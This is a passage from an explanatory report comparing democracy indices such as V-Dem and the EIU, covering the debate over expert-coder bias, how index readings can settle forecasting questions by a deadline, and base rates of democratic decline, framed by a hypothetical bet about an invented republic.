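Nord and colleagues attribute India's decline to harassment of journalists, a less independent media, and attacks on civil society and the opposition. The EIU also recorded a decline in India's civil liberties between 2011 and 2025, the sixth-largest of any country it covers. But the EIU averages its categories, so high scores in some can offset a low score in another, whereas V-Dem's formula partly multiplies its components, which limits this offsetting.

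The labels then turn a difference in score into a difference in regime type. India is well inside its category in both systems. Its EDI is 0.38, well below the level at which countries usually count as electoral democracies, and V-Dem does not place it in the "grey zone" of countries whose label is uncertain. Its EIU score would have to fall by almost a full point for India to become a hybrid regime, and by almost three for it to become authoritarian. Better data would not make the two labels agree, because the systems use different criteria for what counts as a democracy.

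India's classification alone changes the world totals. V-Dem finds that 74% of people live in autocracies. India has almost 1.5 billion inhabitants, about 18% of the world's population, so reclassifying it as a democracy would cut the 74% to about 56%. Of the five largest economies, V-Dem counts China and India as autocracies, whereas the EIU classes only China as authoritarian. A forecaster asked how many large economies will be authoritarian in 2030 would first need to know which index applies.

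The indices also sort countries into different categories. V-Dem has two classes of autocracy and two of democracy, with no equivalent of the EIU's hybrid regimes. Georgia, with an EIU score of 4.36, is therefore an autocracy in V-Dem's classification and a hybrid regime in the EIU's. A forecasting question about "authoritarian" countries could include or exclude Georgia, depending on whether the question's author treats "authoritarian" and "autocratic" as synonyms.

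The indices also disagree about whether other countries are democracies. The EIU lists Malaysia, Thailand, Ghana, Albania and Singapore as countries that rose from hybrid regime to flawed democracy and, apart from a relapse in Thailand, stayed there. V-Dem classes Thailand, Albania and Singapore as electoral autocracies. V-Dem is more lenient on Moldova, which slipped to a hybrid regime in the EIU's index in 2025 but which V-Dem still counts as an electoral democracy, though a doubtful one.

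V-Dem's best estimate is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies in 2025, but it reports that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries are so close to the line between the two. It now classes the United States as an electoral democracy but marks it as possibly still a liberal democracy. The share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in a year, mostly because of this reclassification.

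A report can also contradict itself about a country's classification. The report by Nord and colleagues describes India in one sentence as "an electoral democracy since 2017", but its table of all countries and two other passages put India among the autocracies. The sentence is evidently a mistake, and anyone who used it to settle a bet on India's classification would get the wrong result.

### Agreement on levels and disagreement on changes

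Even so, the indices usually put countries in a similar order. The EIU's commentary gives exact 2025 scores for nine countries: Sweden, Canada, the United States, India, Romania, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. The correlation between those scores and the LDI is 0.92 (1 would mean the two sets of figures lie on a straight line), or 0.99 without India.

Nine countries are a small sample, and a high correlation is easy to get when they range from Sweden to Pakistan. The figure is still better evidence of how far organisations agree than the high correlations between V-Dem's alternative formulas, which all use the same ratings.

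A high correlation between levels does not mean that the indices agree about changes. Suppose that each index gives a country its true level of democracy plus a part peculiar to that index, which may come from mistakes or from a different idea of democracy. Suppose also that the peculiar parts of two indices are unrelated. The correlation between the two indices is then the variance of what they share, divided by that variance plus the variance of the peculiar part:

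correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + peculiar variance)

The LDI's standard deviation across countries, a measure of typical spread, is roughly 0.25, with scores ranging from 0.01 for Eritrea to 0.88 for Denmark. If the peculiar part has a standard deviation of 0.05, about the uncertainty that V-Dem reports for most countries in the upper half of its ranking, then squaring the two figures gives variances of 0.0625 and 0.0025. The correlation between levels is then 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0025), or 0.96.

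Most countries barely change from one year to the next, so suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of only 0.02. If the peculiar part of each index also shifts by about 0.02 a year, the correlation between the two indices' changes is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0004), or 0.5. If it shifts by 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.14. The same two indices that agree almost perfectly about which countries are democratic would then agree very little about which ones got worse this year. Large differences between countries like Denmark and Eritrea hide the disagreements in the scores, but subtracting last year's score removes those differences and leaves the disagreements.

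These inputs are only illustrative, but the published results for 2025 show the kind of disagreement that the calculation predicts.

| Country | EIU, 2024 to 2025 | V-Dem |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Down 0.20 | LDI down 0.18 in the same year |
| Argentina | Up 0.38 | Autocratizing, LDI down 0.17 since 2023 |
| Senegal | Up, now a flawed democracy | Autocratizing |
| Kuwait | No fall | Autocratizing, LDI down 0.17 since 2023 |
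| Bolivia | Up 1.12 | Democratizing, LDI up 0.14 since 2020 |
| Sri Lanka | Up 0.38 | Democratizing, LDI up 0.23 since 2020 |

The EIU and V-Dem agree on the direction of change in Bolivia, Sri Lanka and the United States, but they conflict on Argentina. The EIU lists it among the five biggest improvers of 2025, while V-Dem describes attacks on the media and civil society under President Javier Milei. Part of this conflict comes from the different periods they compare, since a country can recover a little in one year and remain far below its starting point. But V-Dem also blames Argentina for Latin America's renewed decline in 2025, the year in which the EIU recorded the region's first improvement in a decade.

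The indices may sometimes disagree because they record the same event in different years. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024. V-Dem's yearly scores average over the days of the year, so the suspension would count in full only in 2025, when V-Dem recorded a large fall in Kuwait's score. The EIU found that Tunisia was the only country in the region whose score fell in 2025, which would make sense if its analysts had already lowered Kuwait's score in 2024.

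The same averaging affects which country appears to have declined most. In the EIU's index, at least six countries fell further than the US in 2025, and Guinea-Bissau fell furthest, by 0.66. Officers there overthrew the president on 26 November, the day before provisional election results were due. Averaged over the year, the coup would count for only about a tenth of its full effect in V-Dem's 2025 figures, and the rest would appear in the 2026 figures. V-Dem's largest fall of 2025 was in the United States. The answer to a forecasting question about which country's democracy would decline most that year would therefore have been Guinea-Bissau or the United States, depending on the index.

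## Is the measured decline real, or have the experts grown gloomier?

V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU disagree about many countries, but all three base most of their scores on the judgment of people who read the news. If specialists everywhere have become more worried about democracy, they may now mark down conduct they would have accepted in 2005, and the scores would fall even if politics had stayed the same. Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that this probably explains at least part of the recorded decline. Several of V-Dem's leaders replied in the same journal, and researchers have kept testing the idea since.

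### Elections look much as they did

Little and Meng set aside most expert ratings and collected facts that any two informed people should record the same way, such as who won an election. They defined democracy narrowly, centring on free elections whose losers accept the result, and tracked worldwide averages from 1980 to 2021 where the data allowed.

| What they tracked | What happened |
|---|---|
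| How often the ruling party loses an election | Rose until 2000, no clear trend since |
| The winner's share of votes or seats | Generally fell |
| Legal opposition parties and a choice on the ballot (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Countries whose executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% before 1990, about 55% around 2010 |
| Attempts by leaders to evade term limits | 60 out of 234 opportunities from 2000 to 2018, no clear trend |
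| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng averaged twelve objective indicators, mostly about elections and constitutional rules, into a single index. In 2020 that index was almost as high as it had ever been, although the expert-coded averages had already slipped. Of the objective measures they examined, only the jailing of journalists clearly got worse. Leaders who ban parties, take over election authorities or censor the press usually do so to stay in office, so if such conduct had spread worldwide, ruling parties should have been winning more often, but they were not.

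One of Little and Meng's two explanations is a bias that changes over time. In their model, the change in the average score equals the real change in democracy plus the change in whatever news or mood all the coders share. V-Dem's measurement model can't remove that second part, because it corrects for differences between coders but assumes that each coder's standards stay constant. Those standards could have risen because phones and social media make abuses easier to see, or because experts worried about their own country look for the same pattern in the country they rate. Little and Meng also show that academic use of the term "democratic backsliding" grew far more steeply than the scores fell.

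Their own data on attention do not fit this explanation neatly. Reports of backsliding events peaked in 2019 and then dropped rapidly, and *New York Times* mentions of backsliding fell between 2020 and 2021, yet V-Dem's average Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) kept falling until at least 2022. Experts' pessimism may outlast the news coverage that prompted it, but attention and the EDI do not move together closely.

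The other explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods. Little and Meng cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that takeovers by elected executives made up about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90% more recently. They reply that leaders who had become good at subtle cheating would win more elections. They can't rule out that democracy is declining only in ways that take judgement to detect, but they call this "an extraordinary claim".

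It is less extraordinary than Little and Meng suggest. Suppose a government performs badly enough to lose ten points of support, but closes some critical newspapers and loses only six. It may still be voted out, and its loss would look like an ordinary defeat in the data. Little and Meng mention this possibility and know of no evidence either way. Their data also omit much of what the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) measures, such as whether courts can restrain a president in practice.

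### How good are the observable facts?

In the main reply from V-Dem, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) argue that observable indicators also require judgement, since someone has to decide how to count independents or which round of an election matters. One of Little and Meng's main sources is NELDA, a dataset on national elections. When two NELDA coders worked on the same case, they agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% on the hardest question. V-Dem's experts also differ, typically by almost a point on a five-point question, but the published intervals allow for that.

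Several of the indicators also have a very low bar for a perfect score. One rates legislatures from 1 to 7, and a country gets a 7 as long as the largest party holds less than 75% of the seats. China, for example, has data for only four of the twelve indicators and scores a perfect 1.00 on Little and Meng's index from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen massacre. Its score drops to 0.75 in 2018, when Xi Jinping removed presidential term limits. Turkey's best score, 0.95, is for 1980, the year of a military coup.

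Little and Meng had warned against using the index for single countries. A score stuck at 1.00 doesn't distort a study of trends, but a sudden drop does. Their index also falls from about 2018 when they weight countries by population, and China's change of rules probably explains much of that decline.

Missing data are a bigger problem for the trend. Knutsen and colleagues calculate that 43% of the yearly country records lack at least a quarter of the indicators, and that the gaps are more common where V-Dem's EDI is falling. The averages may therefore leave out some of the countries that are becoming less democratic. Little and Meng answer that many gaps come from dictatorships that hold no elections, where a question about who won makes little sense.

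In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) made better use of observable facts. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict each country's expert-coded score from 26 indicators, such as vote shares, turnover and the right to vote. They trained it only on years before 2000, when talk of backsliding was rare, then used it to predict scores for 2000 to 2022 from the same indicators. If coders had become stricter while politics stayed the same, their scores would fall below the predicted ones.

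| World average, 167 countries | EDI | EDI predicted from observables | Freedom House (rescaled) | Freedom House predicted from observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The EDI fell by 0.037 between its 2012 peak and 2022. The predicted score peaked in 2017 and then fell by 0.011, which is within its margin of error. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that a slight decline is real but that "stasis" describes the period better than backsliding. They got much the same results when they changed the cut-off year and when they removed influential indicators one at a time. When they trained the method on earlier periods of growth, it also reproduced the declines of the 1930s and 1970s.

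Freedom House did much worse in this test. Its scores fall from 2006, while the predicted scores keep rising for another decade. Around 2006 the organisation reworded some of its questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, and by the 2023 report it had 128. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that these changes affected the scores, and doubt that the scores reliably track change over time. Freedom House argues in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that an analyst's evidence must meet specific criteria before a score can change. That guards against one analyst's impressions, but it helps less if the criteria or the analysts have changed.

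The gap between the real and the predicted EDI, 0.048 in 2022, has two possible causes that this method can't separate. Coders may have become harsher since 2000, or leaders may have learned to weaken the press and civic groups without changing election results, which would break the old link between observable facts and expert scores. The countries where experts are much gloomier than the model include Hungary, India and Turkey. These cases fit both explanations, because all three feature heavily in news about backsliding and critics accuse their governments of using such subtle methods.

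### Searching for the gloom directly

Knutsen and colleagues tested in several ways whether shared pessimism among experts was lowering V-Dem's ratings. If it were, they argue, scores should fall together in most countries. Between 2012 and 2022 the EDI fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100. Within countries, ratings for censorship and the repression of civic groups often fell, while ratings for vote buying seldom did. This is good evidence against a large bias that affects every country and question equally, but weaker evidence against one that affects only the countries and topics in the news.

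They also checked whether experts had lowered their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any score since 2019, and the changes did not tend to be more pessimistic. But so few experts revise anything that their old ratings are weak evidence of their current mood. An expert who had grown gloomier could rate 2022 more harshly without changing their rating for 2012.

Another test compared yearly changes across countries, on the assumption that a common bias would make them more alike. If anything, the changes have become more varied. However, the test could miss the simplest kind of bias, one that lowers every country's score by the same amount, because it doesn't affect the spread of the changes. A downward shift of only 0.004 a year would produce the entire fall in the average EDI.

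In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues examined the experts themselves. Most of the team belong to Bright Line Watch, which regularly asks political scientists at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The team found that frequent participants in these surveys were no gloomier than occasional ones. In October 2022, experts who tweeted about American democracy every week gave it 66 on average, compared with 65 among those who did not use Twitter. Of 544 experts surveyed in 2023, the 60 who said V-Dem had invited them to rate a country gave higher marks than the others to 12 of 13 countries. The experts as a whole also rated US democracy about ten points higher than the general public did.

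So V-Dem does not seem to recruit unusually pessimistic experts. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that political scientists as a group may still have become more pessimistic. Their surveys started in 2017, after the expert-coded decline had begun, and very few of the V-Dem coders in the sample rated the country they cover for V-Dem.

The most direct test came a year later. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who had coded in 2024. Of these, 88% thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. Experts who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about their own country. To find out whether one view caused the other, the researchers asked a random half about global democracy first and the other half about their own country first. They also asked everyone whether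 restaurants in their country had improved, which should have nothing to do with democracy.

| Average answer (0 = much worse, 1 = much better) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about democracy worldwide made the experts more negative about restaurants but had no statistically significant effect on their views of their own country's democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts keep general gloom out of their judgments on the subject they know best. But the interval for democracy extends to −0.11, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a weak substitute for ten years of alarming news, which both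 groups had already read.

The researchers then compared these opinions with the experts' V-Dem ratings. For the questions that feed into the LDI, they calculated how much each expert's rating of their own country had changed between about 2012 and 2023, as a share of the question's scale. The change was 0.09 more positive for experts with the most cheerful view of the world than for those with the gloomiest. The difference was 0.16 for views of the expert's own country, so local knowledge seems to matter more.

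Marquardt and colleagues call the influence of global pessimism minor. It is small compared with the full width of the scale, but so is the average decline in the experts' ratings. The experts' average view of global trends was 0.18, where 0.5 means no change. If this pessimism directly affected their ratings, it would have lowered them by (0.50 − 0.18) × 0.09, or about 0.03, which is also the size of the average decline. The true effect is probably smaller, because some experts must have become pessimistic about the world by watching their own country. Even so, we can't conclude from the survey that ratings would have fallen on average without the pessimism.

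### What survives the argument

In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng note that none of their critics disputes the figures on electoral competition. They add that no test available at the time examined whether experts' standards had shifted together over the years. The 2025 survey doesn't examine this either, because it questioned its experts only once. Little and Meng also find it odd that V-Dem's leaders play down the difference between "factual" and expert-coded indicators when V-Dem's own codebook separates them. Finally, they ask why leaders who have supposedly weakened their citizens' rights are not staying in power longer, and consider that voters may punish such leaders.

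The measured decline is hard to check partly because V-Dem publishes its experts' scores but not the events behind them. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* asks why V-Dem recorded a decline in Ukraine under a new government that held fairly free elections and arrested no opposition leaders. The experts may have been reacting to the Russian-backed breakaway regions or to a ban on Russian television, but outsiders can only guess.

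The philosopher Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, thinks the dispute relies on too narrow an idea of objectivity. People can be objective by being detached, methods by being reliable, and measures by capturing what they are supposed to measure. Little and Meng question whether the experts are detached, and V-Dem responds by defending its methods. Neither argument can settle whether an index captures democracy, because nobody has an independent standard to check it against. Early thermometer makers also lacked such a standard, so they started with imperfect instruments and used the results to improve them. Crasnow proposes judging a democracy measure by how well it fits with theory, observation and the uses people make of it. On this view, an election count has no special authority just because it is easy to verify.

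Crasnow says that this neither vindicates V-Dem nor shows whether democracy is eroding. It does explain why better data alone won't end the argument. It is less useful to Ines and Tomas, who need to settle a bet, because validating a measure this way can take decades. They might reasonably prefer a cruder indicator that they both accept in advance.

The observable record after 2021 looks much the same. The Loop's *2024 elections*, which uses V-Dem data, reports that a new party or coalition took over the executive in 18 countries that voted in 2024. In eight others the leader changed but the governing party did not, and in 33 the same executive stayed. That is a turnover rate of about 31%, close to the rate of about a third that Little and Meng cite for the 2000s. Incumbent parties also remained vulnerable in the democracies that voted that year, where more than 80% of them lost seats or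 vote share, according to Good Morning America (2024).

The United States was one of the 18 countries. An indicator based on turnover counts the country's 2024 election as a sign of health and would not change until the next election, so it could not have reflected the decline in US democracy in 2025, whatever its size.

Elections around the world seem about as competitive as they were in 2000. The world average has fallen only slightly when every country counts equally, and a modest rise in coders' standards could account for much of that. Such a rise is less likely to explain the large falls in particular countries. India's fall on the LDI since 2008 is about ten times the 0.03 that coders' growing pessimism could plausibly explain, and Little and Meng themselves believe that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic. The republic's fall from 0.62 to 0.51 is also too large for general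 pessimism to be the likely cause, although a smaller bias could have contributed to it.

### Coders who read about AI

None of these studies asked coders about AI, so any effect of AI news on democracy scores is an inference from the wider debate. The worry is reasonable, because experts who read every week about deepfakes and automated censorship could come to see an ordinary election as compromised. Marquardt and colleagues found that the link between global pessimism and ratings was weakest across all of V-Dem's questions (0.05) and strongest for eight broad or vague ones (0.12), including whether an election was free and fair overall. Worry about AI would probably affect the same kind of question. It would also grow as AI spread, so the resulting bias would look just like the harm people are trying to detect.

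V-Dem could test whether the word "AI" affects ratings by using the invented cases that its experts already rate. Half of the experts could read a version in which AI-forged videos circulate before a vote, while the others read a version with a similar number of forged leaflets. If the ratings differed, the word "AI" would be part of the reason. Replacing the experts with language models would not obviously solve the problem, given that Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) called their study of that idea *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*.

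An index made only of observable facts would avoid this bias, but it would miss much of the harm that AI could do. If AI surveillance made journalists censor themselves, fewer would go to jail, and the country would appear to improve. Little and Meng raise a similar doubt about the falling number of murders, which may mean only that dictators have adopted softer tactics. If the surveillance helped the ruling party win, the election figures would show it, but Weitzel and colleagues note that their method can detect such a change only at the next election.

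An observable index could both overstate and understate the damage in the invented republic. Little and Meng's index includes whether earlier elections were suspended, so the country might score lower because the court cancelled the vote, which Tomas considers the system working as it should. The index has no indicator for the licensing of news sites, the damage for which Ines is seeking compensation.

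## Can an index reading settle a question by a fixed date?

Suppose Ines and Tomas agree to use V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) to settle their bet. They still have to decide when to read the index, which yearly release to use, and how far a score must fall to be meaningful.

### When the figures arrive

V-Dem updates its dataset each spring (Lindberg and Medzihorsky, *Data for Politics*, 2020), so it will not have scores for 2030 by the deadline, and neither will the other indices. The table assumes that every organisation keeps to its current publication schedule.

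| Index | Publication | First figures covering December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Every March | March 2031 |
| EIU | Yearly, early in the following year | Early 2031 |
| Freedom House | Yearly, early in the following year | Early 2031 |
| International IDEA | Yearly | During 2031 |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | Every two years | 2032 |
| Polity | Last full release ends in 2018 | None expected |

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is the slowest of the index publishers still active. One recent edition of its index reviewed the period from February 2021 to January 2023. If that pattern holds, the review period that includes December 2030 will end in January 2031, and the edition covering it will be due in 2032. The index covers only 137 developing and transforming countries, which excludes the United States.

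International IDEA also runs a Democracy Tracker, which is quicker than its yearly scores. Its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes how analysts review thousands of documents a month and report events that bear on 29 aspects of democracy. Ines and Tomas could check the tracker in January 2031 for news of the press licences, but they would not find a score there.

Forecasting platforms handle the delay by setting one date for forecasting to close and a later one for the question to resolve. Metaculus' *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025) covers the EIU's score for 2026. Forecasting closed on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, and Metaculus scheduled the resolution for 1 March 2027. A combined estimate from 94 forecasters was 7.37, below the 2025 score of 7.65.

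Even "the score for 2030" is ambiguous, because V-Dem's documents disagree about what a year's score covers. V-Dem's statement accompanying version 16 of its data, issued in March 2026, describes the scores as the situation on 31 December, while the project's handbook describes them as yearly averages. If a change happens in late November, the scores under these two descriptions differ by almost the full size of the change.

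### Figures that change after publication

V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset each March, which corrects scores published in earlier reports. Nord and colleagues call the resulting differences a sign of more accurate data "and not a bug".

The answer to a question about a past year can change when V-Dem reclassifies that year. V-Dem (2025) classed Mexico at the end of 2024 as an electoral democracy, though a doubtful one. A year later, Nord and colleagues described it as an electoral autocracy since 2024. A question on whether V-Dem counted Mexico as a democracy at the end of 2024 would therefore have resolved yes in March 2025 and no in March 2026, although both classifications covered the same year.

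World averages also change between reports. In V-Dem's 2025 report, the average weighted by territory had fallen back to its 1986 level. In the 2026 report it had fallen back only to its 1989 level, even though the United States, one of the largest countries, had declined steeply in the year between. The most likely reason is that V-Dem recalculated its scores.

If Ines takes the invented republic's 0.62 from the March 2028 release and its 0.51 from the March 2030 release, part of the 0.11 fall may come from revisions to the index.

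### How large a change must be

V-Dem's best estimate of the American LDI for 2025 is 0.57, with a 68% interval from 0.51 to 0.62. Nord and colleagues count a change in one of the index's components as real only if it is at least 0.05 and the intervals for the two years do not overlap. The second condition is demanding because most countries in the upper half of the ranking have an uncertainty of 0.05 to 0.06 on either side of their score. Two readings must therefore differ by about 0.11 before their 68% intervals separate.

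The table applies three possible tests to the American fall and the republic's. It assumes that each score has the uncertainty V-Dem reports for countries at a similar level in 2025, and that the errors in the two years are unrelated.

| Test | United States, 0.75 to 0.57 | The republic, 0.62 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 68% intervals do not overlap | Passes | Narrowly fails |
| 95% intervals do not overlap | Fails | Fails |
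| The change exceeds 1.96 times its own standard error | Passes (2.4 times) | Fails (1.3 times) |

So a question that requires a "statistically significant" fall without naming the test could resolve either yes or no, even for the largest yearly decline in American history. But the table probably understates how much we know about changes, because many of the same experts rate a country in both years. An expert who is too harsh in 2027 is likely to be too harsh in 2029, so part of the error cancels out.

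V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries follows a different method, which Maerz, Edgell and colleagues set out in *Episodes of regime transformation* (2024). It uses the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) rather than the LDI, and relies on falls that add up to 0.1. According to the documentation for *get_eps*, the software function that applies the method, an episode ends if the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.1 more gradually, or if about five years pass without a further fall.

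The threshold for total decline filters out noise but delays the answer. A country whose EDI falls by 0.025 a year qualifies only in the fourth year, when V-Dem backdates the start of the decline to the first. V-Dem also identifies endings late. Its 2025 report still counted Bangladesh and Tanzania as autocratizing, but its 2026 report dates the end of both episodes to 2021. Someone who checks V-Dem's list for 2030 in March 2031 could find the republic missing, then see it listed for 2030 in a later release.

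Whether the republic counts as autocratizing under these rules depends on what caused its LDI to fall. It counts if its EDI went from 0.80 to 0.67. If its EDI stayed at 0.80 and only the courts and legislature weakened, it does not count, even though its LDI fell by the same 0.11.

### Countries near a line

A question that depends on V-Dem's regime categories can get different answers for countries with nearly identical scores. Nigeria, Malaysia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia all had a 2025 EDI that rounds to 0.50, but V-Dem calls the first two electoral democracies and the other two electoral autocracies. Their scores differ by at most 0.01, while the uncertainty around each is about 0.06. Nord and colleagues place all four in the "grey zone".

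Whether a country is classed as a liberal or an electoral democracy is harder to predict from its LDI, because a country must pass several tests to count as liberal. Canada is classed as an electoral democracy with an LDI of 0.74, while Italy is classed as a liberal one with 0.64. Eight countries are classed differently in V-Dem's 2025 and 2026 reports: the United States, Jamaica and South Africa moved down to electoral democracy, and Austria, Cyprus, Lithuania, South Korea, and Trinidad and Tobago moved up to liberal democracy. Only four countries had a statistically significant change in their LDI that year, so at least half of the eight changed category without one.

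A country can take years to move from one regime category to another. According to V-Dem, India's status as an electoral democracy became uncertain in 2015. It became an electoral autocracy in 2017, but that classification remained uncertain until 2019. A question with a deadline in 2017 would have depended on a label that V-Dem considered uncertain.

### How often democracies decline

A forecaster needs to know how often such falls happen anyway. V-Dem's published figures give base rates for several kinds of decline, but not always at the round thresholds a question might use.

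| Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|
| LDI falls by more than 0.18 in one year | 36 of 25,464 yearly country records since 1789 (0.14%) |
| EDI falls by more than about 0.10 in one year | 163 records since 1789 (0.64%) |
| LDI substantially and significantly lower after ten years | 48 of 179 countries, 2015 to 2025 (27%) |
| Country drops at least one regime category | About 4% over two years |

A rate of 0.64% a year means that about one country in the world has a sudden EDI fall of that size in a typical year, and that a given country has roughly a 3% chance of one within five years. The rate for democracies is probably higher, because the records since 1789 include many countries that had little democracy to lose. Seizures of power tend to cause the largest falls. Of the six one-year LDI falls since 2000 that exceeded the American one, Nord and colleagues attribute five to military coups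 and one to a president's seizure of power in Tunisia.

Losses of 0.05 in a single year are uncommon too. The second-largest LDI fall of 2025 was 0.06, about a third of the American one, so few countries can have lost 0.05 or more. Such losses are more common over five years because slow declines add up. At least four democracies (Peru, Slovakia, Argentina and the United States) lost 0.17 or more within the five years to 2025. That is more than 4% of the world's roughly 90 democracies, and the share that lost at least 0.10 must be at least as high.

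The rate at which democracies become autocracies depends on whether their classification was already in doubt. V-Dem's 2025 report listed 88 democracies, and its 2026 report classified four of them as autocracies: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Zambia. All four were among the 12 democracies that V-Dem had already marked as doubtful. They are still doubtful cases, now on the autocratic side, and Mexico's change partly reflects a revision of V-Dem's assessment of 2024.

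Taken at face value, four out of 88 in a year implies a risk of about 20% over five years. The total number of democracies fell from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, a net loss of about 1% a year, or 5% over five years. That lower estimate understates the risk because new democracies replaced some of the lost ones. The risk is much higher once a democracy starts to autocratize. Of the 44 countries now autocratizing, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of those have become autocracies. That share leaves out countries that recovered and so left the list.

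At these rates, a question about whether at least one democracy will lose 0.10 on the LDI by 2030 is close to certain to resolve yes, with or without AI. If the question names a particular stable democracy, the probability is a few per cent, unless something more is known about the country.

### Models that forecast the scores

V-Dem's *V-Forecast* project also used V-Dem's data to estimate each country's risk of dropping at least one regime category within two years. It averaged three machine-learning models, which drew on more than 400 variables for 169 countries. To imitate real forecasting, the team trained the models on data up to 2009, forecast 2011 and 2012 from the 2010 data, and repeated the process, moving forward one year at a time.

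In these tests, given a random case that ended in a drop and one that did not, the model assigned the first a higher risk 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a stricter measure, which reflects how many of its alarms are correct, it scored 0.45, against 0.04 for a forecaster who always quotes the base rate. Many of its alarms were still false. The tests were also run on version 12 of V-Dem's data, so the model used corrected scores for 2010 that nobody had in 2011. It would probably do somewhat worse in real time.

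*2022-2023 Forecasts*, by Beger, Maxwell and Morgan, presents the Democratic Space Barometer, an online dashboard that predicts smaller events. The dashboard covers six areas, including elections, checks on government, and media and expression. A "closing event" is a one-year fall in an area's V-Dem index that reaches a threshold the team derived from that area's data. Twelve models estimate the chance of at least one closing or opening event within two years. The licensing of news sites in the republic would be most likely to register in the media area, even if it moved the LDI very little. A country can have a high probability of both kinds of event, which the team interprets as a sign of unsettled politics.

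The latest forecasts on both dashboards cover 2022 and 2023, so they do not include the American decline of 2025. Such a model also could not help with a 2030 deadline until March 2029, when V-Dem should release the 2028 data needed for a two-year forecast of 2029 and 2030.

Longer-range forecasts have had trouble predicting the direction of the trend. Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, reviewed forecasts for 2010 to 2020 that he and a colleague began in 2007 at the US National Intelligence Council, using population projections. They did surprisingly well by his account, but expected too much liberalization in a decade when democracy was mostly retreating. Treisman (2021) estimated from historical data that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was far lower than in any democracy that had failed. V-Dem still counts the country as a democracy,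 which is consistent with that estimate, but a low risk of breakdown did not rule out a 0.18 drop in its score in one year.

### A forecast that settled cleanly

On 1 January 2026, Vox's *26 things we think will happen in 2026* gave a 60% probability that V-Dem would downgrade the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. The journalist Zack Beauchamp, who wrote the forecast, argued that President Trump had broken through constitutional limits on his power but had not compromised the fairness of elections. Beauchamp described his confidence as low, partly because of evidence that democracy ratings may be biased.

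Base rates alone would have suggested a much lower probability than Beauchamp's 60%. V-Dem's 2025 report listed 21 countries as liberal democracies without any doubt, and the 20 besides the United States all kept that status in the 2026 report. Beauchamp was relying on what he knew about one unusual year. In March 2026 V-Dem reclassified the United States as an electoral democracy, so the forecast came true. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. His forecast earns 0.16, and a 50% forecast earns 0.25.

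The forecast was easy to settle mainly because it concerned a label that V-Dem would publish. Anyone could look up the answer without judging whether American democracy had "really" declined or what had caused it. The timing also helped, because the year V-Dem was rating had already ended. The only unknown was how the experts had rated it, and the answer was due within months. Beauchamp's forecast could also have failed in either direction, if the country had stayed a liberal democracy or if it had become an autocracy.

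A speaker made a looser forecast about the same country at the launch of V-Dem's 2025 report. Quoted by Democracy Without Borders, he said that at the current pace the United States would no longer qualify as a democracy "before the end of the summer". No index could have confirmed that by the end of the summer. The 2025 scores came out the following March and put the country's EDI at 0.74, well above the line for a democracy. The speaker could still say he had meant something other than V-Dem's category.

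Vox's wording had two flaws that happened not to matter. It referred to the "leading V-DEM index", but the LDI has no categories. The label comes from Regimes of the World, a separate classification that V-Dem's steering committee does not officially endorse. The losing side might also have disputed the result by citing V-Dem's own doubt about the new label.

Later revisions to the data should not affect how Beauchamp's forecast is settled. He tied it to the release covering "the past year", and Vox promised to check its predictions at the end of 2026, when version 16 will still be the latest data. V-Dem will recalculate the 2025 scores in March 2027 and could, in principle, reclassify the United States as a liberal democracy for that year.

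## What has AI been shown to do to elections and civil liberties?

Vox's forecast came true without anyone having to explain why American democracy had declined, but Ines and Tomas need an explanation, and it has to start from what AI has been shown to do. Researchers have measured AI's effect on opinions in large randomised experiments. The evidence on elections is mostly counts of AI-made content and a few contested cases. The evidence on civil liberties consists of some statistical work on China and a growing set of case histories.

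### Chatbots that argue

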